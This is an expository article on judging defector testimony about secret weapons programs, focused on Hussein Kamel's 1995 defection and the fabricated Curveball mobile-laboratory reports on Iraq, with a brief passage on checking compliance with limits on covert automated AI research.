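# Reliability of defector testimony about secret weapons programs

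## Insiders as a source on secret weapons programs

Defector testimony about secret weapons programs is what people who worked in or close to a forbidden program tell outsiders after leaving. Governments and international inspectors have relied on it since the Cold War, mostly for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which many states have promised by treaty not to build. Its record is mixed. Soviet scientists who reached the West in 1989 and 1992 described a huge biological weapons program that surprised many of their listeners, and their accounts were mostly right. An Iraqi informant code-named Curveball described mobile germ laboratories that did not exist, and the US government used his story in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. It is hard to tell a true account from a false one before anyone has been able to search the sites.

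### Why inspectors turn to insiders

Satellite images show the outside of a site and inspectors can see the machinery inside, but neither establishes what the machinery is for, and with biological weapons they hardly narrow the possibilities. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, a study of the Soviet and Iraqi cases, points out that the fermenters that make medicines, dairy products or biofuels can also make germ weapons, and that the buildings around them show few outward signs. At Stepnogorsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, one building held ten four-storey fermenters that could produce 300 metric tons of anthrax in ten months. Apart from some bunkers, little on the outside indicated this.

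The 1991 bombing of Iraq is a rough test of how much outside observation can reveal, since the targets reflected what Western intelligence thought it knew. Analysts looked for visible signs such as multiple fences, guard towers and air defence batteries. By Smithson's account, they were basically right about two sites, Salman Pak and Al Taji. They missed Al Hakam, an isolated desert plant south of Baghdad that Iraq had built to produce biological agents. They knew of the plant at Al Daura, which also made agent, but it lacked the heavy security they were looking for. They wrongly listed two other sites as production plants, and Coalition aircraft destroyed an infant-milk factory that had no part in the biological weapons program. The aircraft also bombed 19 storage bunkers, but Iraq had put its filled biological bombs and warheads elsewhere.

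People inside a weapons program know its purposes, orders and hiding places. Levi (2004), in *Protected Speech*, notes that governments effectively accepted this before the 2003 war, when they demanded that Iraq let its weapons scientists speak freely to inspectors. Levi argues that chemical and biological programs in particular can escape skilled inspection teams, and that insiders might be able to clarify whether "dual-use" equipment, which has both civilian and military uses, was being used for weapons. After the invasion, the Iraqi nuclear scientist Mahdi Obeidi led American inspectors to parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, buried in his garden. As Brookings (2016) observes, the parts did not prove an imminent threat, but finding them during the prewar inspections would have brought wider agreement that Iraq was misleading the United Nations.

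Secret weapons programs restrict what insiders know and threaten those who might talk. Smithson describes four levels of clearance for Soviet bioweapons scientists. Those at the second level were told that their research would serve only as a defence against an American program, and those at the third learned that it was offensive. Few ever knew the full scope of the work even in their own institute. In Iraq, the head of the biological research team made scientists sign a document in 1991 that set execution as the penalty for talking. Levi concludes from such controls that Mordechai Vanunu, who exposed Israel's nuclear program and went to prison for it, would never have had the chance to do so in North Korea, Iran or Syria. Insiders are therefore likely to be scarcest in the states that outsiders most want to know about, and the testimony of the few who do get out has a great deal of influence.

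### The terms

The CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* defines a defector as a person of intelligence value who volunteers to work for a foreign service in exchange for asylum. For weapons programs, it is more useful to define a defector broadly, as a person who leaves a state or organisation and tells outsiders its secrets. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing, often without leaving the organisation or the country.

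The same glossary describes a handler as the case officer who manages an agent. In practice an agency or an exile group may do this work, so the word covers whoever looks after a source, questions them and passes on what they say. A liaison service is another country's intelligence service that shares reports from its own sources. The government receiving the reports may never meet those sources.

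Access is what a source was in a position to see, hear or read for themselves. *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (Reagan, 2014), a glossary for US Defense Department staff, separates first-hand from second-hand access, which matters greatly when a source repeats what a colleague said. Debriefing is planned questioning of a cooperative source. Vetting means checking a source's identity, access, motives and freedom from outside control. American military doctrine calls this asset validation, and the glossary's definition includes the degree of control that the case officer "or others", possibly a hostile service, have over the source. A dangle is a person whom one service puts in another's path in the hope that the other will recruit them. According to the glossary, Cuban, East German and Soviet services each fooled the United States with large double-agent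 operations.

The same glossary defines a fabricator as someone who "invents or inflates information" for personal or political gain. Invention and inflation are worth distinguishing because an inflated report may still have a true core that careful questioning can recover. In the narrower sense, a fabricator is a source who knowingly invents what they report.

### Four possibilities and two errors

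An insider's account may be true, honestly mistaken, exaggerated or invented. These labels fit individual claims better than people, because someone who is who they say they are (intelligence officers speak of bona fides) can still make false statements. Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, defected to the United States in 1964 and admitted to earlier lies and exaggerations, but the CIA eventually decided that he was a genuine defector. Tennent Bagley, a former CIA officer whose book The Washington Times (2007) reviewed, still firmly disputed that decision decades later.

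Honest mistakes are easy to overlook because tests of sincerity don't detect them. A Soviet scientist with only second-level clearance could have told a Western officer in good faith that the program was purely defensive. Smithson suggests that the Iraqi troops who moved and guarded biological bombs in 1991 may not have understood that the fillings were biological rather than chemical. They could have described the guards, the crates and the route accurately but been wrong about the most important fact, the type of weapon.

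Exaggeration by defectors can be hard to establish. Ken Alibek, who defected in 1992, had been deputy director of Biopreparat, the civilian organisation that served as cover for much of the Soviet biological weapons program. The CIA and the US Defense Department concluded that he had overstated how much agent the Soviet Union could or did produce each year. Later visits to plants such as Stepnogorsk revealed very large production capacity. These visits weaken the charge of exaggeration but do not refute it, because a plant's capacity does not show how much it produced.

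The fourth possibility is that the testimony is invented. The source may make it up for money, for asylum or out of hatred of a regime. An intelligence service that controls the source may also make it up, in which case the source may not know that it is false.

Anyone who has to act on an insider's account can err by believing a false source or by rejecting a true one. Iraq shows how damaging the first error can be. The Silberman–Robb commission (2005) found in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its report to the US president, that virtually all American information on the supposed mobile biological facilities came from Curveball. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country for forbidden weapons, found no evidence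 of biological stockpiles or mobile plants. The whole war should not be blamed on one fabricator, because the estimate also rested on other evidence, much of it equally poor. But the commission counted accepting this source among the agencies' most painful errors.

Rejecting a truthful source leaves less evidence for a commission to investigate than believing a false one. The program continues, and the people who dismissed the warning may never learn they were wrong. Alibek recalled that a scientific debriefer from the US Army's infectious disease institute called his description of engineered pathogens "sheer fantasy". American officials began to accept it only after a former US bioweapons scientist joined the sessions. Serguei Popov, who had developed a weapon that hid one pathogen inside another, said that US intelligence officials did not debrief him until eight years after he arrived,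 and even then hardly asked about his past work. Smithson reports both complaints, but they come from the defectors themselves, who may have had reason to feel slighted. In both accounts, the questioners did not know enough science to understand what they were hearing.

Suspicion can also spread from one source to many. According to an internal study that the CIA released (2019), many officers in its Soviet bloc division practised "mirror reading" in the 1960s. This hindered the development of new sources and cast doubt on existing ones. Officers grew sceptical of information from supposedly tainted people, even when they could have confirmed it.

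An intelligence service that demands more proof before believing defectors will be fooled less often but will turn away more honest people, unless it also gets better evidence. How much proof it should demand depends on what will happen if it believes the report. Acting on a false report could waste a few days and some goodwill by sending inspectors to an empty building, or it could help start a war in which people die.

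### Iraq after the 1991 war

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its forces out early in 1991. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April by 12 votes to 1 with two abstentions, set the terms of the formal cease-fire. Iraq had to accept the destruction, removal or rendering harmless, under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also had to give up any work towards nuclear weapons and declare, within fifteen days, the locations, amounts and types of everything the resolution covered.

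The Council made a new special commission, UNSCOM, responsible for checking Iraq's biological, chemical and missile programs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was to check the nuclear program with UNSCOM's help. Both were to base their inspections on Iraq's own declarations, but UNSCOM could also designate further sites on its own. The embargo on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required. Iraq therefore had a strong reason to appear to have complied, and a single credible insider could undermine that appearance.

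Inspections that start from a declaration suffer badly when the declaration is false. UNSCOM explained why in its October 1995 report, which the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) passed on to the Council. To monitor Iraq in the future, the commission had to know what equipment Iraq had owned, which production methods it had mastered and which suppliers it had used. Iraq had misled it on all three of the weapons types in its charge:

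- On biological weapons, Iraq insisted until July 1995 that it had done only limited research. It then admitted an offensive program but denied having put any agent into weapons. It repeated the denial in early August, in what it called a full, final and complete disclosure. Less than two weeks later it admitted to filled bombs and missile warheads, after Hussein Kamel, who had long been in charge of the weapons programs, had fled to Jordan.
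- On chemical weapons, its declarations in the spring of 1995 concealed the scale of its work on the nerve agent VX.
- On missiles, it declared in 1992 that it had destroyed 89 of them by itself, when the true number was 83. The six extra missiles served to hide the fact that Iraq was building engines of its own.

In 1991 Iraq destroyed many of its weapons without inspectors present, in violation of the resolution, and then used the destruction to hide what it wanted to keep. From then on, inspectors heard true claims that certain weapons no longer existed mixed with false ones, and they had no good way of counting what had been destroyed.

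In November 1990, American analysts judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated program. After the Gulf War, defectors and other sources revealed a program far larger than any intelligence organisation had assessed. Having missed that program, analysts became more willing to believe in another. According to the Silberman–Robb commission, their reasonable suspicion that Iraq was still hiding weapons hardened over the years into a presumption. They came to require evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons, and some treated contradictory information as a further sign of concealment.

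Even a well-placed source might have been wrong about whether Iraq had banned weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found that only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of the decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy the chemical and biological stocks. An Iraqi general outside that group could have sincerely testified that the weapons existed and been wrong.

### Covert automated AI research and the order of judgement

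Covert automated AI research means AI systems doing AI research in secret, in breach of an agreement that restricts it. The systems would write code, run experiments and use the results to build stronger systems, with little human labour. Some proposals for AI agreements would limit such work. Checking compliance would raise the same problem that inspectors faced in Iraq, because computers, like fermenters, have both permitted and forbidden uses. A data centre may look much the same from outside in either case, but an engineer who has read the instructions or seen the experiments could know the difference. Testimony may therefore matter a good deal, though automation could also reduce the number of potential witnesses, since fewer people would be needed for the work.

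Kamel's defection and Curveball's fabrication are the two reference cases for judging insiders who report on secret weapons programs. Investigators first question the source to establish what they could have known and whether they are truthful. They next examine the source's motives and rewards, and then whether handlers shaped the account before anyone else heard it. Then they look for corroboration, meaning evidence from elsewhere that is more likely if the testimony is true than if it is false. An analyst can then say how far to believe the claim, and must be ready to withdraw it if it fails. Investigators can apply the same steps to insiders' allegations about AI companies, including claims that a developer is secretly running prohibited research.

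## Hussein Kamel: what the 1995 defection revealed, and how

Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and, from 1987, the head of Iraq's military industries. He had no technical training, but he oversaw the work on long-range missiles and nerve agents and controlled much of the nuclear program. The Iraq Survey Group thought he was very likely the second most powerful man in the country by 1990. In August 1995 he fled to Jordan. Within two weeks Iraq had admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and had handed over more than half a million pages of records. Iraq did both before the inspectors had interviewed Kamel, so neither was a response to what he told them.

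### What the inspectors had already worked out

UNSCOM already suspected a biological weapons program, largely because of Iraq's purchases of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria. An Iraqi import agency bought nearly 39 tonnes of it in 1988. Iraq said the order was for hospitals, which use the medium to diagnose infections. In an April report to the Security Council, the United Nations (1995) explained why the inspectors did not believe this. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the order would have lasted them about two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. It came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although hospitals normally buy packs of a kilogram or less because an opened pack soon spoils. The types Iraq bought were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin.

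The inspectors found 22 tonnes of the growth medium still in storage and could not trace the other 17. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it after the Gulf War along with the paperwork. But by Iraq's own account, it had sent none to regions without riots and had not resupplied the hospitals that lost theirs, although plenty remained in storage. Iraq also admitted it had "recreated" the documents it first offered as proof.

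According to FAS, a review in autumn 1994 had strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion of Al Hakam, the desert plant that the 1991 bombing missed. Iraq said it built the plant to make animal feed. But the design included an elaborate air filtration system for the animal house, of the kind used for work with infectious material. No foreign contractor had ever visited the site, and Iraq had falsified the paperwork for a fermenter it bought for the plant.

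The inspectors correctly inferred from these purchases and plans that Iraq had probably made biological agents. When Iraq admitted its offensive program on 1 July 1995, it conceded roughly what they could nearly prove, including the production of two agents in large quantities at Al Hakam, but still denied having made weapons. According to the October report to the Security Council, UNSCOM's experts noticed that the gaps in Iraq's July draft declaration fell where fuller information would have revealed weapons or a link to the military. They suspected that the denial was false but could not prove it.

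### Admissions before testimony

Iraq was meanwhile threatening to stop cooperating. On 5 August Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, told Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM, that Iraq would do so unless the Security Council had moved towards lifting sanctions by the end of the month. The United Nations report gives the sequence that followed:

- **7 August.** Kamel left Baghdad, and he reached Amman, the Jordanian capital, the next day.
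- **13 August.** Iraq invited Ekéus back. It said it had discovered that Kamel had been hiding information by ordering technical staff to keep quiet.
- **14 August.** Aziz withdrew the deadline.
- **17 August.** Iraq told Ekéus that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with botulinum toxin, anthrax and aflatoxin, a fungal poison that causes liver cancer.
- **20 August.** Iraqi officials directed Ekéus to a farm where he found the documents.
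- **22 August.** Ekéus interviewed Kamel in Amman.

Iraq could not be sure what Kamel was saying in Jordan, but it knew which secrets he could reveal. *Iraq's Arsenal Was Only on Paper* (Gellman, 2004) describes a six-page handwritten letter that Hossam Amin, the official who dealt with the inspectors, sent to Saddam's son Qusay five days after the defection. Amin wrote that Kamel had recently received a detailed briefing on the strong and weak points of Iraq's concealment. He then listed the secrets that Kamel knew and Iraq had not declared, including the biological agents in missile warheads, a crash program to build an atomic bomb from French reactor fuel by 1991, and the real purposes of several sites. According to *Turmoil in Iraq*, Saddam also sent his elder son Uday and another relative to Amman to ask for the fugitives back, but King Hussein of Jordan refused.

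Once a government believes a defector will reveal a secret, it gains little by continuing to hide it and risks being caught in another lie. If it confesses first, it can claim to have changed its policy and blame the defector for the old one. Iraq did both, though MEES's *The Political Scene* (1995), an energy newsletter report from that month, called the attempt unconvincing.

Admissions of this kind are strong evidence, because a government that wants sanctions lifted has no reason to confess to filling warheads it never filled. They also don't depend on the defector's honesty. Kamel only had to know the secrets, be out of Iraq's reach and be someone whose absence the regime would notice. A junior technician's defection would probably not have had the same effect. However, a frightened government will tend to confess what it thinks the defector knows and may hide the rest.

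The defection almost certainly caused the August admissions, since Iraq had repeated its denial as recently as 4 August. But the inspectors' earlier work deserves credit for the July admission, and it gave them something to check the new account against. Ekéus, interviewed by Krasno (1998) in *Yale-UN Oral History*, rejected Iraq's claim that UNSCOM had found nothing by itself. He said that Iraq had at first declared only half of its Scud missiles and that the inspectors had detected the others.

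### The documents in the chicken house

On 20 August, as he was about to leave Baghdad, Ekéus complained publicly that Iraq had not handed over a single document. Soon afterwards, an Iraqi general suggested he stop at a farm that the general said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekéus's team found boxes of papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and some banned missile parts. Most of the papers concerned the nuclear program.

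Iraq's account of how the documents came to be at Kamel's farm was false. The Iraq Survey Group later reconstructed the story from the people who had moved them. After Kamel fled, Qusay questioned the officer who was guarding the archive in a Baghdad safe house. The officer was ordered to take it out of the city and burn it. He and his men had destroyed about a quarter of it in nearly two days when new instructions arrived. Someone had thought of using the papers to incriminate Kamel, so a convoy took the rest to his farm by night. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if somebody had thrown dirt over them to make them look long undisturbed. The accusation was still partly true, because in 1991 Kamel had ordered the weapons establishments to gather their technical documents and give them to the security services to hide.

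Although Iraq had staged the discovery, the papers were useful because they contradicted its declarations. In March 1995 Iraq had described its work on the nerve agent VX as a laboratory effort that ran from April 1987 to September 1988 and then stopped. UNSCOM concluded from the new material that the program had begun by May 1985, reached industrial scale and continued until December 1990. Iraq then admitted that in 1990 it had made 65 tonnes of choline, enough for about 90 tonnes of VX. UNSCOM said the chemical had no other use.

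The archive was also incomplete in ways that suited Iraq. It contained no records from the military industries' headquarters or the defence ministry. Gellman, who covered UNSCOM for The Washington Post, pointed out in Frontline's *A defector's revelations* that the biological papers described research but not the filling of weapons.

### The interview of 22 August

By the time Ekéus met Kamel, he had Iraq's admissions and had seen the boxes. Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM accompanied him. Kamel spoke Arabic for about three hours while an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court translated and Smidovich took notes. The resulting document, UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), is a summary of translated speech, although it is often called a transcript, so readers should not rely heavily on the exact wording of any one sentence.

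Several of Kamel's answers add almost nothing to what his questioners already knew. When asked about missile warheads carrying biological agents, he said there had been very few. Ekéus suggested "25?" and Kamel said yes. Iraq had given Ekéus that number five days earlier, so Kamel's agreement does not independently confirm it. Kamel also agreed to several site names that his questioners proposed. When Ekéus asked whether Iraq had researched Ebola and haemorrhagic fevers, Kamel said yes, but added that he did not remember medical names. The viruses Iraq admitted working on were camelpox, a rotavirus that causes diarrhoea, and a virus that causes haemorrhagic conjunctivitis, an eye infection. Kamel may have half recognised the word "haemorrhagic", but an investigator who kept only the "yes" would have recorded it as a senior defector's confirmation of an Iraqi Ebola program.

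Kamel did not agree with everything he was shown. Zifferero showed him a document, received by fax that April, that purported to be a letter to Kamel about the nuclear program. Kamel called it false before Zifferero gave an opinion. He objected to its opening phrase and the writing in its upper corner, and said that nobody would have sent him such details. The IAEA had already concluded that the letter was a fake. A defector trying to make himself more valuable could have vouched for it, and one who was guessing might have done so to please his questioner. Kamel also dismissed a man connected with the document, the nuclear scientist Khidhir Hamza, as a professional liar.

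His most useful answers were details that nobody had suggested to him. He described a site called Sodash, where workers digging for a new project had found buried nuclear equipment. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of Britain's official investigation of the war, notes that inspectors had not known of this project. He also said that Saddam's special guards were hiding computer disks about the nuclear program, and that Qusay and a general named Kamal Mustafa knew where. Nine years later, the Iraq Survey Group named the same two men when it described how the guards had moved the archive. Ekéus told Krasno that a stray name from a defector could mean nothing to most investigators but a great deal to those who already knew the related facts.

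Kamel was vague about when Iraq destroyed its biological weapons. He first said it was after the inspectors arrived, then before they came, and then in the month they came. But he consistently said that the weapons had been destroyed. He said that nothing remained of the biological weapons, that not a single missile was left, and that he had personally ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons. The best-known sentence in the note is his summary: "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." The wording is loose, since he said a few moments later that there had never been any nuclear weapons.

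Kamel was equally clear that Iraq had kept the means to start again. He said that blueprints and moulds for making missiles survived, along with nuclear designs on microfiche, and that the special guards had hidden two Russian missile launchers, one of them in pieces. He called keeping the launchers "the first step to return to production". During the interview he called in a companion, Major Ezzeddin, whose farm had been one of the hiding places. Ezzeddin knew nothing about the launchers. He confirmed that two moulds had been on the farm but said that someone took them away in 1992.

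### How his claims held up

After the 2003 invasion investigators could compare the note with searches, captured papers and interviews with the officials concerned. The main claims fared unevenly:

| What Kamel said | What later evidence indicated |
|---|---|
| Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons | Right in substance. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam ordered the destruction of undeclared weapons in July 1991, and searchers found no remaining stocks. |
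| He had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons | Largely right. The group found that Saddam gave the 1991 order to Kamel himself. Some old mustard gas shells survived. |
| No banned missiles were left | Searchers found none. |
| Iraq had kept blueprints and technical records | Right. The group traced the hidden archive from place to place. |
| The special guards had two launchers | Unconfirmed. The group found that the missile forces had hidden launchers after the war, which makes the claim plausible but does not establish that these two existed in 1995. |
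| The VX program ended with the Iran–Iraq war in 1988 | Wrong, according to the documents that UNSCOM obtained. |
| There was no crash program to make a bomb from reactor fuel | Wrong. Iraq had admitted it, and Amin had listed it among the secrets that Kamel knew. |

The Iraq Survey Group concluded overall that Iraq's capability in these weapons "was essentially destroyed in 1991" and that Saddam hoped to rebuild it once sanctions ended (quoted in emptywheel, *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness, Saddam Hussein*, 2009). Kamel had told UNSCOM much the same. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) was more guarded about biological weapons after 1991. It reported some troubling activity, including domestic production of growth medium, but no direct evidence that Iraq had used the medium to make anthrax.

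His errors are harder to explain than his vagueness. He had run the military industries while the VX work continued, but he told Ekéus that he did not remember any chemical weapons production restarting before the Gulf War, then conceded that there might have been a little. He said much the same about missile tests with chemical warheads, and Iraq admitted to three of them the following month. His denial of the crash program may have been garbled in translation, because he went on to say that the centrifuges had not been ready, which could mean that the plan existed but could not have worked. He may also have been playing down projects he was responsible for.

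### Motives, return and death

In *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, an interview with Fischer for TIME that September, Kamel said he had left for the good of the country, citing the wars, the debts and the executions. The Iraq Survey Group gave more weight to his feud with Uday and suggested that he also wanted to get out before a revolt brought the family down. The Iraqi Intelligence Service's *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service* (1995), written three weeks after he fled, gives the regime's private view. It mentions that Saddam had put the industrial ministries under presidential audit, that security officers had begun to investigate Kamel and that Kamel had recently failed to win a party leadership post. It also accuses King Hussein and the Americans of grooming him to replace Saddam, but offers little evidence. Kamel did call publicly for his father-in-law's overthrow,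 and he may well have hoped to succeed him.

Kamel was untruthful when his own reputation was at stake. He told Fischer that he had met no American officials, which TIME's sources contradicted. He told UNSCOM that it was a "joke" to hold him responsible for Iraq's concealment. But according to the Iraq Survey Group, he had told Saddam's secretary in 1991 that Iraq need not declare its biological program and that he would have the scientists hide the evidence in their homes. He told UNSCOM that staff had taken documents home but did not say who had asked them to.

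His statement that the weapons were gone is different, because it did little for his ambitions. A man who wanted foreign help in toppling Saddam would have done better to report a hidden arsenal. But the claim also reflected well on Kamel, who had carried out the destruction, and if he hoped to govern Iraq he would have wanted sanctions lifted. In a January 1996 interview with Clawson and Pipes, Ekéus described him as "a doer more than a policymaker" who had wanted cooperation with the UN so that the economy could recover.

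Kamel found life in Jordan disappointing and returned to Iraq in February 1996, apparently on a promise of pardon. The authorities separated him and his brother from their wives, both Saddam's daughters, and the women divorced them within days. Relatives led by Ali Hasan al-Majid, seeking to restore the family's honour, then came to the house where the brothers were under arrest. In the shooting that followed, they killed both men, their father, their sister and her children. At the end of the August interview, Ekéus had suggested that he and Kamel might meet again once his staff had studied the farm documents, but after the killings no one could question Kamel further about VX or the crash program.

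### Whether he was still holding back

Many people who dealt with Kamel suspected that he had not told everything. *What did Kamel Say?* (2003), a post on the blog Technology Job Is No Excuse written shortly before the war, cites a Guardian report that one former UN inspector had come to regard him as a consummate liar. British officials accepted his account of the biological program, but Tim Dowse, a British intelligence official, told the Iraq Inquiry that they had doubted he was in a position to know that the chemical weapons were gone. That doubt now looks mistaken, since Saddam had ordered him to destroy them.

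Physical evidence also supported the doubters. In a January 1999 report circulated by Türk and van Walsum (1999), UNSCOM said that remains at a destruction site did not fit Iraq's claim to have destroyed 15 biological warheads at the same time, and concluded that Iraq had kept some of them beyond July 1991. Inspectors had also recovered a dozen mustard gas shells, their contents still at least 94 per cent pure, and Iraq could not account for 550 others. These were good reasons to continue inspecting but much weaker reasons to believe in a large arsenal, because a warhead kept beyond July 1991 might have been gone by the autumn, and Iraq said it had lost the shells.

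The best evidence that Kamel was candid is Amin's letter. Amin was telling Saddam's son how much damage to expect, so he had good reason to be complete. He stated that Iraq had destroyed its biological agents in the summer of 1991. Gellman showed the letter to Ali Shukri, a Jordanian officer who had debriefed Kamel and had suspected him of keeping something for himself. Shukri read it twice and said that Kamel had held nothing back. Amin thought the only important thing Kamel did not know was where some of the archive was, which fits the fact that Kamel could not tell UNSCOM exactly where the disks were.

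Gellman had a copy from someone who said that he had found the original in a presidential office. Western investigators and Iraqis who knew Amin judged it authentic, but an American official said that the government could not verify it without the original. Even if it is genuine, Shukri's conclusion is slightly too strong. Every secret on Amin's list came out, but through Kamel's debriefings, Iraqi admissions and new inspections together, and in UNSCOM's own note Kamel denies one of them. He may have been franker with the Jordanians. On the evidence available, he slightly distorted the history of programs he had run but told the truth about what was left of them.

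Kamel's revelations made that truth harder to believe because they exposed a campaign of deception directed from the top of the Iraqi state. Dowse told the Iraq Inquiry that this "very much coloured our approach thereafter".

### How leaders quoted him before the war

President George W. Bush said in a televised speech on 7 October 2002 that the defection had forced Iraq to admit making large quantities of anthrax and other biological agents. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, told the Security Council on 5 February 2003 that documents gathered because of the defection had revealed Iraq's production of VX. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, cited Kamel in the House of Commons later that month. Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed Its Wmds* contrasted these three statements with what Kamel had told UNSCOM. Bush and Powell described Iraq's past production accurately,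 but they were arguing about what Iraq possessed at the time, and neither mentioned that Kamel had said the weapons no longer existed.

The three leaders could have mentioned Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons and explained why they doubted him, so that their audience could weigh the reasons. Britain had reservations about his access, and UNSCOM had never been able to verify the destruction. Instead, the audience heard of a defector who had exposed Iraq's weapons, and would naturally have taken him as a witness that Iraq still had them. It is unclear whether the leaders knew of the statement. *The Defector's Secrets*, Barry's Newsweek article that first disclosed the interview, reported that Kamel gave the same account to American and British intelligence officers, so the leaders' governments at least had the chance to learn of it.

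UNSCOM had also kept the statement secret. Cornwell (2003) reported in *Allies hushed up weapons' destruction* that the inspectors wanted Iraq to keep fearing what Kamel might have told them, so that it would reveal more. This made sense in 1995, when fear had just led Iraq to disclose more than it had in four years of inspections. But the secrecy lasted more than seven years, long after Kamel was dead and Iraq had little reason left to worry about him, and the public was denied a statement that bore directly on the case for war.

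Newsweek published its story on 24 February 2003, less than a month before the invasion began on 20 March. A CIA spokesman called it "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue" the same day. Two days later, according to Green Left's *'Star witness' told US that weapons were totally destroyed* (2003), the Cambridge academic Glen Rangwala obtained the full note, and anyone could then read what Kamel had told the inspectors. Few American news organisations took up the story. FAIR, a press-monitoring group, later complained that reports about the danger of Iraqi chemical weapons had overshadowed it.

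## Curveball: how a false account of mobile laboratories was believed

While Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons was still secret, American analysts came to rely on another insider, Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. American intelligence knew him as Curveball. He said that Iraq was building germ-weapon plants on trucks, but no such trucks existed. People who dealt with him or his reports began to notice problems in May 2000. Colin Powell still presented the story to the UN Security Council in February 2003, and the CIA did not withdraw it until May 2004.

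### What al-Janabi claimed

Al-Janabi flew into Munich in November 1999 on a tourist visa and applied for asylum. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* (2005), which drew on interviews with about 30 current and former intelligence officials, reports that he first said he had embezzled government money and faced prison or worse at home. After the Germans sent him to a refugee centre at Zirndorf, near Nuremberg, he began to talk about weapons. A Der Spiegel series quoted in The American Prospect describes a rumour among the Iraqis there that one easy way out was through the German secret service's office just outside the gates.

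Curveball told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Kamel's Military Industrial Commission had recruited him from university in 1994. He said that from 1995 he had designed equipment for trucks that could brew biological agents, working under Rihab Taha, a microbiologist who had helped lead the earlier program. He also said that in 1997 he had helped assemble one of these mobile plants at Djerf al-Naddaf, a cluster of warehouses southeast of Baghdad, where a farm project to improve seed served as cover. He named more than a dozen colleagues, gave dimensions and temperature ranges, and helped the Germans build a scale model of the site that showed how the trucks drove in and out. He named other sites too, but said he knew of them only second-hand.

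It is unclear how much Curveball claimed to have seen. BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that he never said he had made any agent or watched anyone make it, and that he had heard only rumours of a 1998 accident that killed 12 technicians. According to American documents, he claimed much more. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *CURVEBALL Background* (2005), a memo by the agency's director, calls him a self-described project manager with intimate knowledge of the program. According to the Silberman–Robb commission's *Case Study*, he claimed to have been present at the accident. The Germans did let an American doctor test his blood for signs of exposure, which would have made little sense if he had only heard a rumour. But the CIA could not check his exact words because the BND would not let it see the original transcripts, as Prados (2007) reports in *The Record on Curveball*.

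### A hundred reports and no vetting

Two BND case officers and a team of scientists debriefed al-Janabi from January 2000 to September 2001, in a mixture of Arabic, English and, later, German. The BND wrote summaries in German, which staff of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in Munich translated and summarised again. The DIA then sent 95 reports to the rest of the American intelligence community. CIA analysts obtained material for five more reports from meetings with foreign intelligence officials.

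Each step made it easier to lose or distort information. Robin Butler, who led Britain's inquiry into prewar intelligence, told the Los Angeles Times that incomplete BND reports had led British analysts to assume that the trucks could make weapons-grade agent. Al-Janabi had spoken only of a liquid slurry unsuitable for bombs or warheads.

The BND refused to let the Americans question al-Janabi, saying that he disliked Americans and would not talk to them, and that he spoke no English. Kundnani (2011) traces the claim that he disliked Americans to his handler, who resented American intelligence. When investigators visited al-Janabi's mother after the invasion, she was shocked to hear that he supposedly disliked Americans. She showed them his bedroom, which was full of posters of American rock stars.

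An agency can investigate a source it cannot meet, and the CIA's operations officers routinely try to, but the DIA did not do so with Curveball. Its officials told the commission that they were only a "conduit" for the reports and that analysts validated a source by finding his information credible. But analysts reading reports in Washington could judge only whether his story was consistent, technically plausible and in keeping with the job he said he had held, not whether he had held it. *Case Study* points out that checking this was the job of the people who collect intelligence. When a CIA office finally raised the lack of vetting, on 11 February 2003, a DIA division chief wrote that he was "shocked" by the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable.

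Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence, compared the reports with earlier intelligence and found them plausible. UN inspectors had long suspected that Iraq made germs in vehicles, and in 1994 they stopped trucks in Baghdad marked "Tip Top Ice Cream", which turned out to contain ice cream. Al-Janabi dated the mobile program to 1995, when inspectors were closing in on the fixed plant at Al Hakam, so Iraq appeared to have moved its production just in time. In an October 2001 assessment, the CIA used his story to explain Iraq's July 1995 confession, reasoning that Iraq could admit to the old program because it was already planning a mobile one.

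Kamel's testimony should have raised a question about this account. He was still running Iraq's military industries in May 1995, when the planning supposedly began, and three months later he told UNSCOM that nothing remained of the biological weapons. According to the Der Spiegel series, he told the BND the same.

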